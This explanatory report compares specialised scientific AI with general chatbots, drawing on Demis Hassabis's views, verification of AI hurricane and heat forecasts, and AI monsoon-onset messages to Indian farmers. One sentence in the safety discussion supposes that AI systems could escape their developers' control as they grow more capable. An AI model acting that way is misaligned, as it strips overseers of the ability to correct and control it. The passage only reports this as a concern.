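# Scientific AI Compared with General Chatbots: The Benefits, the Evidence and the Case for Putting Science First

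## What is being compared, and who says science should come first?

Artificial intelligence (AI) includes two rather different kinds of system. Some do a single scientific job, such as forecasting the weather, predicting the shape of a protein, or estimating the effect of a change in DNA. Others, which most people now mean by AI, hold conversations, write, translate and program, and their developers compete to make them more capable at everything at once. Some researchers and AI leaders think society would have benefited more, at less risk, if developers had concentrated on the scientific tools first. The best known of them is Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the London laboratory DeepMind (now Google DeepMind), who shared a Nobel Prize for one of those tools and also spent years in charge of Google's general systems.

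### The terms

A *domain-specific model*, or specialised model, learns from one field's data to make one kind of prediction or design. The usual example is DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the three-dimensional shape a protein folds into from its amino acid sequence, written as a string of letters. Biologists care about the shape because it largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold 2 cannot do other tasks, such as summarising an article about the protein or suggesting which protein to look at next.

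A *general-purpose model* can perform a wide range of tasks. Most are large language models, which developers first train on very large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues, and then train further to follow instructions. Google's Gemini, for example, accepts a written request, with or without an attached picture or document, and produces text, computer code or an image. The same model can draft a letter or attempt a mathematical proof.

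A *chatbot* is a general-purpose model that a company offers to the public through conversation. OpenAI's ChatGPT, for example, takes in the user's latest message and the conversation so far, and produces a reply. The word describes a way of delivering a model more than a separate technology. Gemini, for instance, is the name of both a model and a chatbot app. *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) reports that the app had more than 950 million monthly users by August 2026.

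An *agent* is a general-purpose model set up to plan and carry out a series of actions with tools. If a coding agent is given a program that crashes, it opens the files, runs the program, changes a line and runs it again until the crash stops. An agent takes in a goal and some means of acting. In this example it produces a repaired program, whereas a chatbot might only have explained how to repair it.

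The line between specialised and general AI is less clear than these definitions suggest. In an April 2026 interview with Abram, *The Hardest Problem AI Ever Solved, with Google DeepMind CEO*, Hassabis described narrow systems that use general algorithms without being general themselves. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which he discusses in the transcript on Versolexis, is an example. The same learning method mastered both Go and chess starting from only the rules, but each trained copy plays a single game. An agent can also use a specialised model as a tool, so one research project may well use both.

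Specialised models don't suit every scientific question. *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026) sets out three conditions that DeepMind looks for. First, the problem should amount to a search through more possibilities than anyone could check one by one. Second, there should be enough data to learn the layout of that space, or a simulator that can generate more. Third, there should be a clear quantity to maximise or minimise. Protein folding meets all three. An average protein could take roughly 10³⁰⁰ shapes, structural biologists had worked out about 150,000 structures over three or four decades (just about enough, Hassabis says), and a protein tends to settle into a shape with low energy. Choosing which hypothesis deserves an experiment seems to fail the third condition, because nobody knows how to define the quantity to maximise. Hassabis regards asking the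 right question as the hardest part of science, so "more AlphaFolds" would help with only some scientific work.

### How the two paths parted

DeepMind began with games. Its AlphaGo program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and Hassabis took the victory as a sign that the methods were ready for scientific problems. He explained in Scientific American's *One of the Biggest Problems in Biology Has Finally Been Solved* that games had only ever been a convenient testing ground and that "the end goal was to develop things like AlphaFold." That took five or six years. In late 2020 AlphaFold 2 far outperformed the other entries at CASP14, a contest in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. Research groups usually ran a server to which scientists sent one sequence at a time. In 2021 DeepMind decided instead to predict the structure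 of every protein known to science, some 200 million, and to give the results away.

Language turned out to be easier than DeepMind had expected. Hassabis says in the Versolexis transcript that he and his colleagues thought the field might need up to three more breakthroughs before machines could handle language and abstract concepts. Transformers, a neural-network design from Google researchers, were enough when combined with some reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results. Several laboratories had such models by 2022. OpenAI released one to the public that November as ChatGPT, more or less as a research experiment, and Hassabis says neither OpenAI nor its rivals foresaw how fast it would spread.

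Google treated ChatGPT as an emergency. In April 2023 it merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, Google Brain, and announced that Hassabis would lead the development of its "most capable and responsible general AI systems", the basis for its next products. He had been leading Google's response to ChatGPT for eighteen months when the Nobel Prize in Chemistry was announced on 9 October 2024 (Axios, 2024). Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared half of the prize for AlphaFold, and the biochemist David Baker received the other half for designing new proteins.

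Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported that Jumper had since left for Anthropic, which makes the general-purpose model Claude, and that Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, was leaving to co-found Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. These moves are weak evidence about which sort of model serves science better, but they suggest that the two camps draw on the same small group of people.

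### What Hassabis would have done

The most quoted remark comes from Hassabis's interview with The Guardian in August 2025. He said that, given the choice, he would have kept AI in the laboratory for longer and "done more things like AlphaFold, maybe cured cancer or something like that". When Abram read these words back to him the following April, Hassabis stood by them and described the plan in more detail.

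In the Versolexis transcript, he imagines that the last stages of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, would have gone slowly. The best scientists would have worked together in a "CERN-like effort", named after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states fund jointly, and made sure they understood each step. He thought this might take a decade or even two longer. In the meantime, laboratories would have built many narrow systems like AlphaFold, and the public would have benefited from the results, perhaps cancer cures or new materials, without waiting for AGI.

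Hassabis objected to the pace of the work and the order in which things reached the public. He did not propose giving up general AI. In the conversation with Manyika, he has no doubt that foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build their products, will form the backbone of any future AGI. The scientific tools were meant for use while AGI was still being developed.

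He also concedes that the way AI actually developed has had many benefits. Competition has sped up progress, including towards good uses. Ordinary people can try systems that are perhaps three to six months behind those in the laboratories, which lets society adjust gradually. Millions of users also expose faults that no in-house test would find. But he weighs these benefits against a "ferocious commercial pressure race", as the Versolexis transcript words it, and the added rivalry between the United States and China.

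Hassabis's opinion carries weight because few people know both kinds of system so well from the inside, and because he was criticising a race in which his own employer is a leading competitor. But he was describing a history that did not happen, and he did not estimate what would have been lost by taking the slower course. He also has a stake in the answer. According to what he and Pichai told staff, he handed the daily running of Google DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu in August 2026 and became chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. He also became chair of Google DeepMind, which builds both kinds of model. He still leads Isomorphic Labs, an Alphabet company that designs drugs with successors to AlphaFold and whose prospects depend heavily on specialised models. Fortune lists among his views that commercial success is vital for keeping resources like AlphaFold free to the public.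 That comes close to an argument against his own wish, since it implies that products such as chatbots help pay for the science.

He has also changed his view of the timing. In the conversation with Manyika, published early in 2026, he did not think existing systems were close to AGI. By August he was telling staff that it felt "close at hand". If the later judgement is right, little remains of the long interval that the narrow tools were supposed to fill.

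Others have taken his regret further. *Do Not Disturb My Circles*, by Dubach, argues that resources were misallocated. It puts the cost of training AlphaFold 2 at under $1 million, against an estimated $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. (Dubach's own inputs, 128 chips for 11 days at $32 an hour each, give about $1.1 million, which barely affects the comparison.) Dubach concludes that scientific AI had enough money but lacked people and institutional attention, which the chatbot race drew away. However, the comparison understates what AlphaFold cost, because it leaves out years of salaries and, above all, the 150,000 protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring with very expensive equipment. The next AlphaFold may be expensive in a field with no such archive.

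### A different complaint about general intelligence

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) reaches part of the same conclusion by different reasoning. Hassabis accepts AGI as the goal but regrets the way it is being pursued, whereas these sixteen researchers, from universities, non-profit groups and companies including Google, object to the goal itself.

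The paper describes six "traps" that make it harder for researchers to choose good goals, and argues that talk of AGI makes each one worse. People use the same word for different things and wrongly think they agree. Vague concepts lead to badly designed experiments and to claims that nothing could refute. Goals that rest on political or ethical choices are treated as purely technical. Which goals win depends more on incentives or luck than on merit. Developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for, which the paper calls "generality debt". And people outside a few rich companies, including experts in the fields that AI is supposed to transform, get little say.

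Definitions of AGI illustrate the first trap, because a system could meet one and fail another. OpenAI publicly defines AGI in terms of outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite press reports of an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft under which AGI arrives when OpenAI has systems that can generate at least $100 billion in profits. Hassabis's definition concerns the range of the human mind and does not mention money.

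They propose setting specific goals, pursuing many of them by many methods, and letting more disciplines and communities help choose them. This could mean spreading computing power more evenly across different lines of research instead of devoting most of it to AGI. They consider the objection that AGI only needs a better definition, and admit that they cannot rule out a version of the goal that avoids the traps. But they think that AGI is attractive because it promises one unifying aim, which is what they want to get away from, and that the word now has too many utopian and dystopian associations for a careful definition to overcome.

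Predicting a protein's structure is a specific, checkable goal that fits this advice. But Blili-Hamelin and colleagues do not argue that science should come first, and their pluralism counts against giving priority to any single goal, including science. Their argument is also about concepts and incentives, and they do not measure and compare what specialised and general-purpose models deliver. A company could stop using the term AGI and keep building the same models.

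### Three claims to test

The case for putting science first depends on three claims. Any one of them could be true while the others are false, so each needs its own evidence.

1. **Specialised models bring large benefits.** The evidence has to come from outside the computer. A more accurate forecast helps only if somebody acts on it, and a predicted protein structure helps patients only if it leads to a better treatment or an earlier one.

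2. **Those benefits compound.** A compounding benefit raises the rate of later gains. A good storm warning saves lives once, and forecasters must do the work again for the next storm, whereas a free library of protein structures might speed up every laboratory that uses it. Hassabis speaks of "root node problems", whose solution opens whole new branches of research. But a slow stage further on can swallow the gain. By his own figures in the Versolexis transcript, a drug takes about ten years to develop and only about one in ten gets through all the clinical stages.

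3. **Specialised models are safer to build.** Hassabis has two main fears about AI: that people will turn it to harmful ends, and that systems will escape their developers' control as they grow more capable and act more on their own. A model that only puts out protein shapes gives little cause for the fear about control, since it does not plan or act. Misuse is another matter, because a tool that helps to design medicines might also help somebody to design a poison.

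All three claims are comparative, even when their supporters do not say so. Specialised models could do a great deal of good and still do less than general ones would with the same people and computers. The main argument against putting science first is that general-purpose models will lead to the same discoveries faster, because one system that can read the literature, write code and plan experiments can work in every field at once. If so, holding such models back would delay the cures that the specialised tools were meant to bring. In a World Economic Forum podcast, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, says he expects AI to help cure cancer, but he also warns of "immense and grave risks".

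## How do AI weather models work, and how accurate are they?

Weather forecasting is a good first test of whether specialised models bring large benefits, because forecasters find out within days whether they were right. It also meets two of Hassabis's three conditions unusually well, since forecast error is a clear quantity to minimise and models can learn from decades of past weather.

### From equations to examples

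Forecasters have long relied on *numerical weather prediction*, which means solving the physical equations of the atmosphere on a computer. They start with an estimate of the atmosphere's current state, called an analysis. Satellites, aircraft and ground stations leave large gaps, so weather centres combine their readings with a recent forecast to make the analysis complete. The computer then applies the equations to every cell of a three-dimensional grid to calculate how the atmosphere will change over a series of small time steps.

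Small errors in the analysis grow as the forecast runs on, so weather centres run an *ensemble*, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting points. If 10 of 50 forecasts bring a storm ashore in Florida, the chance of landfall there is about 20%. Researchers usually compare new models with the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) ensemble, which uses grid cells about 9 km across. Each such forecast needs an enormous supercomputer, according to a then science officer at the US National Hurricane Center (National Weather Service, *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*).

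An AI weather model starts from the same kind of analysis but replaces the equations with relationships learned from past weather. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, by Alet, Andersson and colleagues, describes how this works in Google's WeatherNext Cyclones. Many other models work in a similar way.

1. The developers need an archive of past weather, and most use ERA5, ECMWF's hourly reconstruction of the global weather since 1959. ERA5 is not a collection of raw measurements. ECMWF fed historical observations, 12 hours' worth at a time, into a physics model that it had used for daily forecasting in 2016, and the model filled in the gaps. Google's team took the years from 1979 to the start of 2018.

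2. The neural network receives two successive states of the atmosphere, six hours apart, and predicts the state six hours later. Each state covers about a million points on the globe, with temperature, wind, humidity and other variables at 13 levels of the atmosphere as well as at the surface. The training program compares the prediction with what ERA5 has for that time, adjusts the network slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this several hundred thousand times.

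3. To forecast further ahead, the program feeds the network's output back in as its next input. A 15-day forecast takes 60 such steps. Errors build up along the way, so in the last stage of training the network practises on chains of up to eight steps, or two days.

4. The program repeats the whole forecast with some random variation each time, which produces an ensemble.

A 15-day forecast takes about a minute on one of Google's AI chips. Training the model requires much more computing, but the developers do it only occasionally.

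### From GraphCast to WeatherNext

Google DeepMind's GraphCast, which appeared in Science in 2023, skipped the fourth step and produced a single forecast. Its developers trained it to minimise squared error, which pulls the forecast towards the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow has a one-in-five chance of reaching 40°C and will otherwise reach 34°C. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the average, 35.2°C, which matches neither outcome and doesn't show the risk of dangerous heat.

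GenCast, published in Nature in 2025, dealt with this by producing an ensemble of forecasts. It used diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. Its network started from random noise and repeatedly refined it into a plausible weather map, which took about 40 passes through the network for each step of the forecast.

The current models, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherNext Cyclones, need only one pass through the network. The program draws 32 random numbers that slightly alter the network's calculations, and the network then produces one plausible forecast from the current weather. A new set of 32 numbers produces another forecast. Google's team also trained four separate networks and pools their forecasts, because networks that start from different random settings make somewhat different mistakes.

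The training score had to change as well. WeatherNext uses the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which judges a whole ensemble at once:

CRPS = average distance between the forecasts and the outcome − ½ × average distance between pairs of forecasts

A lower score is better. The first term penalises forecasts that miss, and the second gives some credit for spread. On average, an ensemble scores best when its forecasts vary exactly as much as the weather might. In tests on 2023 weather, Alet and colleagues found that WeatherNext Cyclones scored better than ECMWF's ensemble on 99.2% of the combinations of variable, height and lead time, by about 11% on average. Its forecasts reached a given level of error an average of about 26 hours later than ECMWF's.

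### Learning from 5,000 storms

Tropical cyclones (hurricanes or typhoons, depending on the ocean) have been hard for every kind of model to predict. Large air currents steer them, so a model needs to cover the globe to predict their track. Their intensity, or maximum wind speed, depends on processes in a small core around the eye, which require a very fine grid to model. Meteorologists have therefore used global models for track and regional models for intensity. HAFS, the leading American regional model, uses 2 km grid cells around the storm.

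WeatherNext Cyclones does both jobs with cells 28 km across. According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), the network trained jointly on global weather and on IBTrACS, an international archive of nearly 5,000 past storms. The network works with maps, so the team converted the archive's tables into that form. One map gives the probability that a cyclone's centre lies at each place. Others give the wind speed, pressure and size the cyclone would have if its centre were there. A tracking program then extracts the storm's path and strength from these maps. Google DeepMind has published the work in Nature and released both models for free.

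A 28 km grid is too coarse to represent the ring of violent wind around a cyclone's eye. The network instead estimates the wind speed from the surrounding conditions, having been trained on thousands of cases in which experts had worked out the speed afterwards. Google DeepMind says the accuracy at this resolution surprised scientists and is not yet fully explained.

A referee for Nature asked why the two kinds of training had to happen together, since the cyclone predictions never feed back into the weather forecast and a second model could estimate the storms afterward. The team replied in the *Peer Review File* (2026) that 5,000 storms are too few to learn from alone, and that a network already trained on global weather needs fewer examples. The team's later experiments only partly support this. Joint training by itself improved track forecasts slightly, and only from about five days ahead.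 Most of the improvement in intensity forecasts came from predicting wind speed directly instead of reading it off the coarse weather map.

AI weather models run fast enough to produce very large ensembles of forecasts. Google supplied 50 scenarios for each storm in 2025 and 1,000 in 2026. An outcome with a one-in-200 chance will usually be missing from 50 scenarios but should appear about five times in 1,000. Such an outcome might be a storm that strengthens explosively just before it reaches a city.

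### The 2025 hurricane season

The National Hurricane Center (NHC) issues the official forecasts for the Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific, and checks them all after each season. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, express the accuracy as *skill*:

skill (%) = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

For tracks, the baseline is a simple statistical model that extrapolates from the storm's recent movement and the behaviour of past storms, without using any information about the current atmosphere. In the Atlantic in 2025, the official forecasts for 48 hours ahead missed the storm's position by 99 km on average. Their skill was 72%, meaning that their average error was 72% smaller than the baseline's, which must therefore have been about 353 km. When forecasts are already good, a small difference in skill can mean a fair difference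 in kilometres. For example, a rival with errors 10% smaller would miss by 89 km and have a skill of 75%.

Google's model was the only one to beat the official Atlantic track forecasts from 12 to 72 hours ahead, though the margin was small. In the eastern Pacific, it beat the official forecasts from 48 to 120 hours ahead, in a season when those forecasts set accuracy records. The comparison leaves out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five Pacific ones because Google's forecasts were not available for them.

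The results for intensity were closer. In the Atlantic, the official forecasts beat every model at 12 and 96 hours, and were about level with Google's, the best of the models, at other lead times. In the eastern Pacific, Google's was the best single model up to 48 hours, and the regional hurricane models were better after that. Intensity was difficult to forecast in the Atlantic that year. Three of the five hurricanes reached Category 5, the top of the scale, and there were 23 episodes of rapid intensification, in which the wind strengthens by at least 30 knots (56 km/h) within a day.

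Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica on 28 October, is the most cited case. Google DeepMind says its model predicted both the storm's rapid intensification and its landfall, and that this helped the NHC warn people in advance. Hogsett confirms that the AI models' forecasts converged very early on the likely track and strength. He also warns against judging a tool by a single storm, and notes that the traditional models did better on some others.

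### A full day better than what?

Google DeepMind claims that its three-day cyclone forecasts are as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models, a gain it equates with a decade of progress. In an official record, the same model is only slightly ahead. The results differ mostly because the two comparisons use different baselines.

Google's claim is based on comparing its model with other individual systems on the storms of 2023 and 2024. For the track, the main comparison was with the average of ECMWF's ensemble. Alet and colleagues found that WeatherNext Cyclones could forecast 27 hours further ahead than ECMWF before its average error reached 300 km. ECMWF's ensemble had gained about 22 hours on the same measure over the previous decade. The corresponding gain for intensity was 40 hours, but that was over HWRF, an older regional model that newer ones such as HAFS have replaced.

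The NHC's forecasters look at many models and at consensus forecasts, which combine the models' predictions. If one model puts a storm 60 km too far west and another puts it 40 km too far east, their average is 10 km out. Between 2023 and 2025, the best individual model for Atlantic tracks was about 5% less skilful than the official forecasts at most lead times. The forecasters were therefore already ahead of the systems that Google used as its baseline, and Google's model slightly outperformed the official forecasts.

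The NHC began using AI models in its live forecasting in 2025, so its forecasters had often seen the Google model's output before issuing the official forecasts that the model narrowly beat. Comparing the two is therefore a poor way to measure what the model added, and may underestimate it. A better test is to add the model to the consensus forecast and see whether the consensus improves. One of Nature's referees, who had seen such a test in the manuscript, wrote that the improvement was large.

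### The 2026 season

Preliminary figures for 2026 are more favourable to Google's model. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, published comparisons up to 6 September by James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief. Across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, the model's track errors were smaller than those of the official forecasts, by as much as 30% at five days. Its intensity forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones, and a consensus that corrects its member models for their recent biases was more accurate than either.

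Emergency managers who have to order evacuations need forecasts that are steady as well as accurate, so the NHC deliberately gives up a little accuracy to avoid large changes every six hours. For Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September, Google's model had by far the smallest track errors, but at first its forecasts changed far more than the official ones.

AI and physics-based forecasts differed most clearly for Hurricane Isaias, which reached Destin, Florida, on 9 October as a Category 2 storm. The physics-based ensembles of ECMWF and the US weather service forecast a track too far west and a landfall at least a day late. Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, reports that from three days out, Google's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours and came closest to the actual location. A day's error matters a great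 deal to people deciding when to leave. However, this is only one storm, and the analysis was preliminary.

Two public AI systems were less accurate than Google's on Isaias but much more accurate than the physics-based ensembles. ECMWF launched its AI ensemble in July 2025, and the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the weather service's parent agency, launched its own that December. Both run alongside the older ensembles.

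ECMWF's AI model has predicted the tracks of tropical cyclones well but their intensity very badly. Lowry describes its skill for intensity as essentially negative, meaning that its errors were larger than those of the simple baseline. Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* that AI models persistently underestimate the strength of storms. According to Lowry, ECMWF's correction cut the error to a third in tests on 2025 storms, but so far it applies only to the single forecast, not the ensemble.

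The cause seems to be partly the training. ECMWF's *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts* compares versions of its model trained with and without long chains of forecast steps. Training on long chains improved the predicted tracks but made the predicted storms weaker. A version without this training kept most of the improvement in tracks, matched ECMWF's physics model on intensity and beat it beyond 36 hours. The weakening is probably another result of the averaging problem. When a network cannot predict exactly where a storm will be in several days, it can reduce its expected error by spreading the storm over a wider area.

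Much of this record comes from people who have worked with Google. Cangialosi, Martinez and Franklin all co-wrote the Nature paper, as did Hogsett, who has since left the NHC and founded HurriLab, the company that analysed Isaias. The NHC's method of checking forecasts long predates the AI models and leaves little room for favouritism. Outsiders have also reached similar conclusions about tracks. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026), a study from French research institutes and the insurer AXA, tested three AI models on 178 cyclones. The method behind WeatherNext 2 located the storm better than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that the researchers could score.

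### Weather that the model has never seen

The equations of physics apply to a storm of any strength, but the relationships an AI model learns from past weather might not hold in new conditions. Climate scientists use the term "grey swan" for an event that is physically possible but too rare to appear in the historical record.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, created such events artificially. They trained one version of FourCastNet, an earlier AI model, on all the ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. For other versions, they first removed every cyclone of Category 3 or above, either worldwide or from only one ocean basin. All the versions forecast everyday weather about equally well, so ordinary accuracy scores would not have revealed the difference. But the version trained without any strong storms could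 not accurately forecast the Category 5 storms of 2018 to 2023. Versions missing strong storms from only one basin did better, because they could apply some of what they had learned from storms elsewhere.

Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, studied real cases of record-breaking heat, cold and wind around the world. They found that AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, especially for heat. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) contrasts this finding with that of Olivetti and Messori, who found in 2024 that AI models were marginally ahead of physics-based models on the most extreme 5% of heat and wind events.

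Wessel, Spuler and colleagues argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) that the earlier comparisons between AI and physics forecasts were unfair. The AI models were mostly from GraphCast's generation, which predicts the average of the possible outcomes, while the physics forecast was a single run, which can hit or miss an extreme. An average will nearly always look too mild on record-breaking days, however good the model is.

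They therefore compared ensembles with ensembles, using every heat record over land in 2022. They counted a temperature as a record if it was above ERA5's highest for that place, month and hour between 1979 and 2017. Depending on the lead time, 39% to 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in ECMWF's ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. At three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 was also 24% better than ECMWF at giving the right probability of a record. A routine statistical correction to ECMWF's forecasts reduced the share of records hotter than every forecast by about as much, but improved the probabilities by only 14%.

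The study compared the forecasts with ECMWF's own analysis. Google had fine-tuned its models on that analysis, which might have favoured the AI, but readings from weather stations gave the same result. The larger limitation is that the study covers only heat, in a single year.

The newer results are consistent with Sun's experiment, because a local record can resemble events elsewhere in the training data, while a grey swan is missing from the record everywhere. A temperature that is unprecedented in London may be ordinary in Madrid, and a network trained on global data has learned from Madrid's weather too. Melissa was exceptional, but the training data included earlier Category 5 storms. Nobody has yet shown that an AI model can forecast a grey swan. Such forecasts are also the hardest to test, because there is no real case to check them against until one happens.

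Some of this weakness remains for cyclones. Chalumeau and colleagues found that the WeatherNext 2 method located the strongest winds well but underestimated their speed, whereas ECMWF's physics ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference. However, they took the wind speeds from the weather maps. WeatherNext Cyclones predicts the maximum wind separately, which helps to explain why it does much better on intensity in the NHC's figures. AI models may also be weaker on unusual tracks. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather, an earlier Chinese AI model, beat physics-based models on tracks overall but did worse on the few storms that turned abruptly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

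### Rain, and the continuing need for physics

There is less evidence about rainfall. WeatherNext Cyclones predicts it, but the 99.2% result against ECMWF's ensemble covers only wind, temperature, pressure and humidity. One of the referees said rainfall still needed work. The most encouraging evidence comes from *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), which compared three older AI models with ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast on extremes of pressure, temperature, wind and rain. Using a method that allows for the averaging problem, it found that the AI forecasts were more informative in most settings. This is promising for rain, but it is little guide to how well the models would forecast any particular flood.

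AI weather models still depend on physics models. A physics model produced ERA5. ECMWF's operational analyses provided the data for the last stage of WeatherNext's training, and they still provide the starting point for each new forecast. A referee objected that the system therefore does not run from observations to forecast on its own, and Google's team agreed. Alet and colleagues also acknowledge that, through this data, their model benefited from the same advances that had improved ECMWF's forecasts, so the "decade of progress" built on several decades of public investment.

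Some researchers are starting to build AI models that forecast directly from observations, without a physics-based analysis. These models may eventually remove the dependence on physics, but they will need observations even more. Cangialosi and colleagues found that NHC forecasts were more accurate when US coastal warnings were in force. They believe this is because more data comes in at those times, particularly from government aircraft sent into the storms. One of Nature's referees worried about cuts to public weather services and warned the team against giving the impression that AI had solved the problem.

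## Do better forecasts make people better off?

A forecast helps only if somebody acts on it. A simple calculation called the cost-loss model shows why the same forecast can be valuable to one person and useless to another.

### What a forecast is worth

Suppose a farmer can protect a crop against flooding at a cost of 20 each season. The chance of a flood is 30% each season, and a flood would do 100 worth of damage to an unprotected crop. Without a forecast, the farmer should protect the crop every season, because flood damage would otherwise average 30 a season.

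Now suppose a forecast puts the chance of a flood at 50% in half of all seasons and at 10% in the other half. When it gives 50%, protection costs 20 and avoids an expected loss of 50, so the farmer should pay for it. When it gives 10%, the expected loss is only 10, and the farmer does better to take the risk. The average cost falls to 15:

½ × 20 + ½ × 10 = 15

| Strategy | Average cost per season |
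|---|---|
| Never protect | 30 |
| Always protect | 20 |
| Follow the forecast | 15 |
| Follow a perfect forecast | 6 |

The farmer should protect the crop whenever the chance of a flood is higher than the cost of protection divided by the loss, which here is 20%. A forecast that only varied between 25% and 35% would therefore be worth nothing to this farmer, even if its probabilities were exactly right. The original forecast would be worth nothing to a neighbour whose protection costs 60, since neither a 10% nor a 50% chance of a flood would justify buying the protection. It would also be worth nothing to somebody who cannot raise the 20.

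Forecasters rarely know how much a bad sowing decision would cost each farmer. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) concludes that forecasters should give people probabilities and let them decide. A 30% chance of a false start to the rains may be too much for a family that lives off one crop, but acceptable to a family with a wage. Telling everyone to sow, or not to sow, would be wrong for one of these families.

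### Text messages to 38 million farmers

From May 2025, India's Ministry of Agriculture and Farmers' Welfare sent weekly text messages to about 38 million farmers in 13 states, giving the chances that the monsoon rains would soon begin in their area. Researchers led by the University of Chicago produced the forecasts, and Precision Development (PxD), a non-profit that advises small farmers by phone, designed and tested the messages. According to the University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth, the state government of Odisha reached nearly a million more people by voice message.

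The start of the rains matters because much of Indian farming depends on a single wet season of about four months. Farmers who sow after the first showers can lose their seedlings if a dry spell follows, but those who wait too long lose growing time. The India Meteorological Department (IMD) predicts weeks in advance when the monsoon will reach Kerala, at the country's southern tip. But that date has little connection with when the rains begin elsewhere, and IMD's forecasts of the monsoon's progress across the country gave only one to three days' notice.

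To choose the models, Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*, tested six AI models and ECMWF's physics-based model on past monsoons. In central India, most predicted the local start of the rains up to 15 days ahead with errors about two days smaller than the historical average date gave. At 16 to 30 days, most were no better than the average. According to the university's announcement, Google's NeuralGCM and ECMWF's AI model, AIFS, consistently outperformed the others, but the paper found no model that was best across all regions and measures. The physics-based model was one of two that remained useful for about three weeks.

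The AI models had an advantage partly because they can run on a desktop computer and are fast enough to produce forecasts for decades of past seasons. The team could therefore test the same version it would later use. AIFS learned entirely from data, while NeuralGCM combines physical equations with a neural network.

### Competing with what farmers already know

Researchers usually judge a forecast of the monsoon's start against the historical start dates for the same place. Aitken and colleagues considered this too easy a test, because farmers can see whether the rains have started. In one area of south-central India, the historical record gives a 9% chance that the rains will begin in the week after 26 June. But if the rains haven't started by 26 June, farmers can rule out all the earlier dates. The record gives a 21.4% chance of a start after that day, so the chance for the coming week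 rises to 42% (0.09 / 0.214).

The team built a statistical model, called the "evolving-expectations" model, that makes this correction every week using 124 years of rain-gauge records. They decided to release only forecasts that beat it, because some farmers would take the messages at face value and might end up worse informed than before.

The AI models alone did not meet this standard for forecasts more than a week ahead. NeuralGCM's probabilities were overconfident, and even after the team corrected them, the evolving-expectations model was better on some measures at longer lead times. The definition of onset was part of the problem. To avoid false starts, the team counted a wet spell as the onset only if no ten-day dry spell followed within 30 days. Predicting the onset 30 days ahead would require a 60-day rainfall forecast, which is well beyond current AI models.

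The solution was to combine all three in a regression that estimates the probability that the rains will begin in each of the next four weeks, or later. Its inputs are the evolving-expectations probabilities and, from each AI model, the wettest five days and the driest ten days predicted for each week. A predicted wet spell counts more at times of year when the rains often begin in earnest, and less when, judging by past years, a false start is likely. The AI models also influence the forecast more for the coming week than for four weeks ahead.

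Aitken and colleagues measured accuracy mainly with the Brier score, which averages the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. In tests on the years 2000 to 2024, the combined forecast for the coming week was about 15% better than the evolving-expectations model and 25% better than the historical dates. The advantage shrank at longer lead times but persisted up to four weeks ahead, and the improvement on the historical dates was 5–10% over all four weeks. Some of these years overlap with the AI models' training data, which may have inflated the results. The gains were smaller in a separate test on 1965 to 1978.

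Some of the improvement came without AI. For the coming week, the evolving-expectations model, which uses only rain-gauge records and a rule of probability, was about 10 percentage points better than the historical dates.

The 2025 monsoon was a good test of the system. It reached the Indian mainland on 24 May, eight days early, then stalled on 29 May for more than two weeks. The early arrival led many people to expect early rains in their own areas. The forecasts predicted the pause, and their Brier score was about 20% better than that of forecasts based on historical dates.

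However, the messages came too late for some farmers. They covered 28 areas, each roughly 200 km across, and in seven of these the rains had begun, by the team's definition, before the first message went out. The team left these seven areas out of its accuracy figures because the problem was with the delivery rather than the model. But a farmer deciding when to sow would have needed a forecast that was both accurate and on time.

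### What the farmers did

There is some evidence that the messages changed farmers' decisions. The Press Information Bureau's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transforming Indian Agriculture* (2026), an Indian government document, reports that 31–52% of the farmers surveyed in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar changed their planting decisions because of the forecasts. They mostly adjusted how they prepared land, when they sowed, or which crops and supplies they chose.

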